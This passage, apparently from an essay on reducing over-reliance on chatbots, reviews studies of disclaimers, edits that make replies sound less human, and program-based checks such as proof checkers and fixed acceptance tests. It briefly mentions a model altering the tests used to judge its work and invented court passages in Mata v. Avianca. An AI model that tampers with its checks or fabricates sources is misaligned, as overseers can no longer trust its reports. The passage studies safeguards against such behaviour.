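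The chatbot's information about sunscreen was correct, so a more effective notice would have made people doubt something true. Any notice that appears on every answer has this defect, because it gives readers no reason to doubt one answer more than another, whereas the red marks pointed to particular numbers. People who see such a notice hundreds of times above correct answers may reasonably stop reading it. A company might still want the notice for legal reasons, and a few participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues suspected that the hedges were meant to avoid liability.

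### Editing out human-like wording

Researchers have proposed many ways to make chatbots sound less human, but have tested few of them. Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Dehumanizing Machines*, found 11 earlier papers that recommended such edits to a system's output, only five of which had tested whether the edits made it seem less human-like.

To find more edits, the researchers recruited 350 people in the United States and showed each person four replies from language models. The participants highlighted whatever seemed human-like and rewrote the reply to remove it. At least one person found something human-like in about 80 per cent of the replies. The researchers listed 28 kinds of edit, drawn from the rewrites and the earlier papers. These include removing the word "I", apologies, compliments and claims to remember the past. Participants also removed unrequested detail because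 it suggested a thought process, and corrected spelling and arithmetic because mistakes seemed human.

Some edits clearly failed. When a chatbot claimed to have been a teenager from 2008 to 2012, one participant changed "teenager" to "young AI", so the reply still described an invented youth. The researchers didn't test whether readers relied less on the rewritten replies, so the list only suggests edits to test.

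In the experiments already described, removing "I" or words such as "know" did not generally change people's trust, but they agreed with fewer wrong answers from a neutral chatbot than from a warm one.

The researchers in the sunscreen experiment tested another cue on 1,059 people. Some read a conversation that appeared message by message with a typing indicator, and others saw the same content all at once under headings. The researchers expected the message-by-message version to seem less objective, but people found it more objective, trustworthy and credible, whether the messages came from a chatbot or a scientist. Removing the typing effect might reduce trust a little, although the headings could also have contributed to the difference. Because the content was true, lower trust would again have been undesirable.

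The list also includes opposite ways of handling uncertainty. Some participants deleted words such as "maybe" from factual statements because they implied that the system could feel doubt. Others added such words to opinions so that the system would not seem to have a view of its own. Cheng and colleagues point out that either edit can make text seem less human, depending on the context. But the two edits could have opposite effects on reliance. A developer who deleted every "I'm not sure" from factual answers would remove the only kind of wording that made people more accurate in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

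A plainer style could also strengthen the machine heuristic. Many participants tried to make the replies sound neutral and objective, and one changed "I'm ready!" to "I'm prepared for input". If people associate this style with exactness, they may believe a wrong answer more readily. To test this, researchers would have to give people the same right and wrong answers in both styles and count how many right and wrong answers they accept in each.

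Editing out human-like wording would also remove its benefits. Many participants found human-like replies easier and more natural to use, though some also found them creepy or worried about deception.

### Having a program check the model's work

The measures so far try to make people better judges of an answer. Another approach is to ask the model for something that a deterministic program can judge. In the case of the shop's delivery charge, the work could go like this:

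1. The shop writes its rule as a formula. If g is the price of the goods after any voucher, and g is at least zero, the bill is g when g ≥ 50 and g + 4 when g < 50.
2. A language model writes a program to calculate the bill, together with a formal proof that the program always follows the formula.
3. A proof checker, which is an ordinary program, goes through the proof line by line and accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic.
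4. If the checker accepts the proof, the shop uses the program for every order. The model takes no further part.

The proof has two cases. When g ≥ 50, the program sets delivery to zero and returns g. When g < 50, it sets delivery to 4 and returns g + 4. If the model makes the earlier mistake of typing > instead of >=, the bill is wrong at g = 50. No valid proof then exists, so the checker will reject any proof the model offers, however fluent or convincing it might seem to a person.

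The proof is also much stronger than a run of successful tests, because it covers every order that the formula covers. The shop keeps the program that passed, so it doesn't matter that the model might write a different one tomorrow.

The proof doesn't check whether the formula was the right one. The formula still charges £4 for an empty basket, since g = 0 gives a bill of 0 + 4. It also doesn't allow for vouchers worth more than the goods. With a £15 voucher on a £10 order, g is −5 and the program would calculate a bill of −£1, so the shop would owe the customer £1. The proof is valid in both cases. A weak formula is even worse, because if the shop had asked only for proof that a bill never exceeds the price of the goods plus £4, a program that always bills nothing would pass.

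In mathematics, a proof checker can also confirm that a model's proof establishes a formal statement, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement and its definitions express the intended theorem. If the model writes its proof only in ordinary language, someone also has to check every step, and good prose can mislead that person.

Most software has no formal proof, so developers use tests and other automatic checks instead. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose letting a model work by any method, provided that checks fixed in advance decide whether to accept the result. In their example, a model adds a feature to a payment system to reject invalid IBANs (international bank account numbers). Its work must meet seven conditions. For example, the new feature must pass its own tests, and the older tests must still pass. The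 model may not use unapproved outside code or alter the tests used to check its work.

They describe three possible runs. The first program passes. The second uses an unapproved outside library, so the checks reject it, even though it might work correctly. The third has different code from the first but behaves the same in everything the checks cover, so it passes too. But nobody has specified whether the system should accept an IBAN in lower-case letters, so two programs could both pass and treat the same customer differently.

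Mandl and colleagues don't measure how often such checks catch errors or how much effort they take, though they acknowledge that choosing the conditions takes work. They recommend the method mainly for tasks where checking a result is much easier than producing it. Fixing a bug in code with a good set of tests is such a task, but advising someone whether to leave a job isn't, because nobody can write a test for that advice.

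Passing a check can also create misplaced confidence. A customer who learns that software has "verified" a bill may assume that the shop's rule was fair and complete, but the software only compared the bill with the formula. In 1979, De Millo and colleagues had a similar worry about the message "VERIFIED". An experiment could measure this effect by giving people programs that pass their checks but follow a faulty rule, and recording how many people notice the fault.

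A program can at least check quotations from documents. Suzuki built a deterministic system in which a language model judges whether a medical device meets a requirement and quotes its evidence, and a fixed rule then looks for each quotation in the source. The system produced 776 assessments from 337 public documents about blood glucose meters. Every output was identical when Suzuki repeated the process in a different order, on another machine with the same type of graphics chip, and on a later day. In a separate test with several requests at once, making the model's output repeatable added 18 per cent to the running time. The results changed on a different type of chip, so reproducing them also requires a record of the hardware.

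A similar check against a complete collection of court decisions would have caught the invented passages in *Mata v. Avianca*, but it would not catch a real passage that doesn't support the conclusion. When Claude Opus 5.5 reached opposite verdicts on the number of glucose meters, it quoted the same document both times. For "Satisfied" it cited a study that used ten meters, and for "Not satisfied" it cited another that used five meters with two replicates each. If both quotations are in the document, both verdicts pass the check, and an expert still has to read both studies and decide which one the requirement is about.
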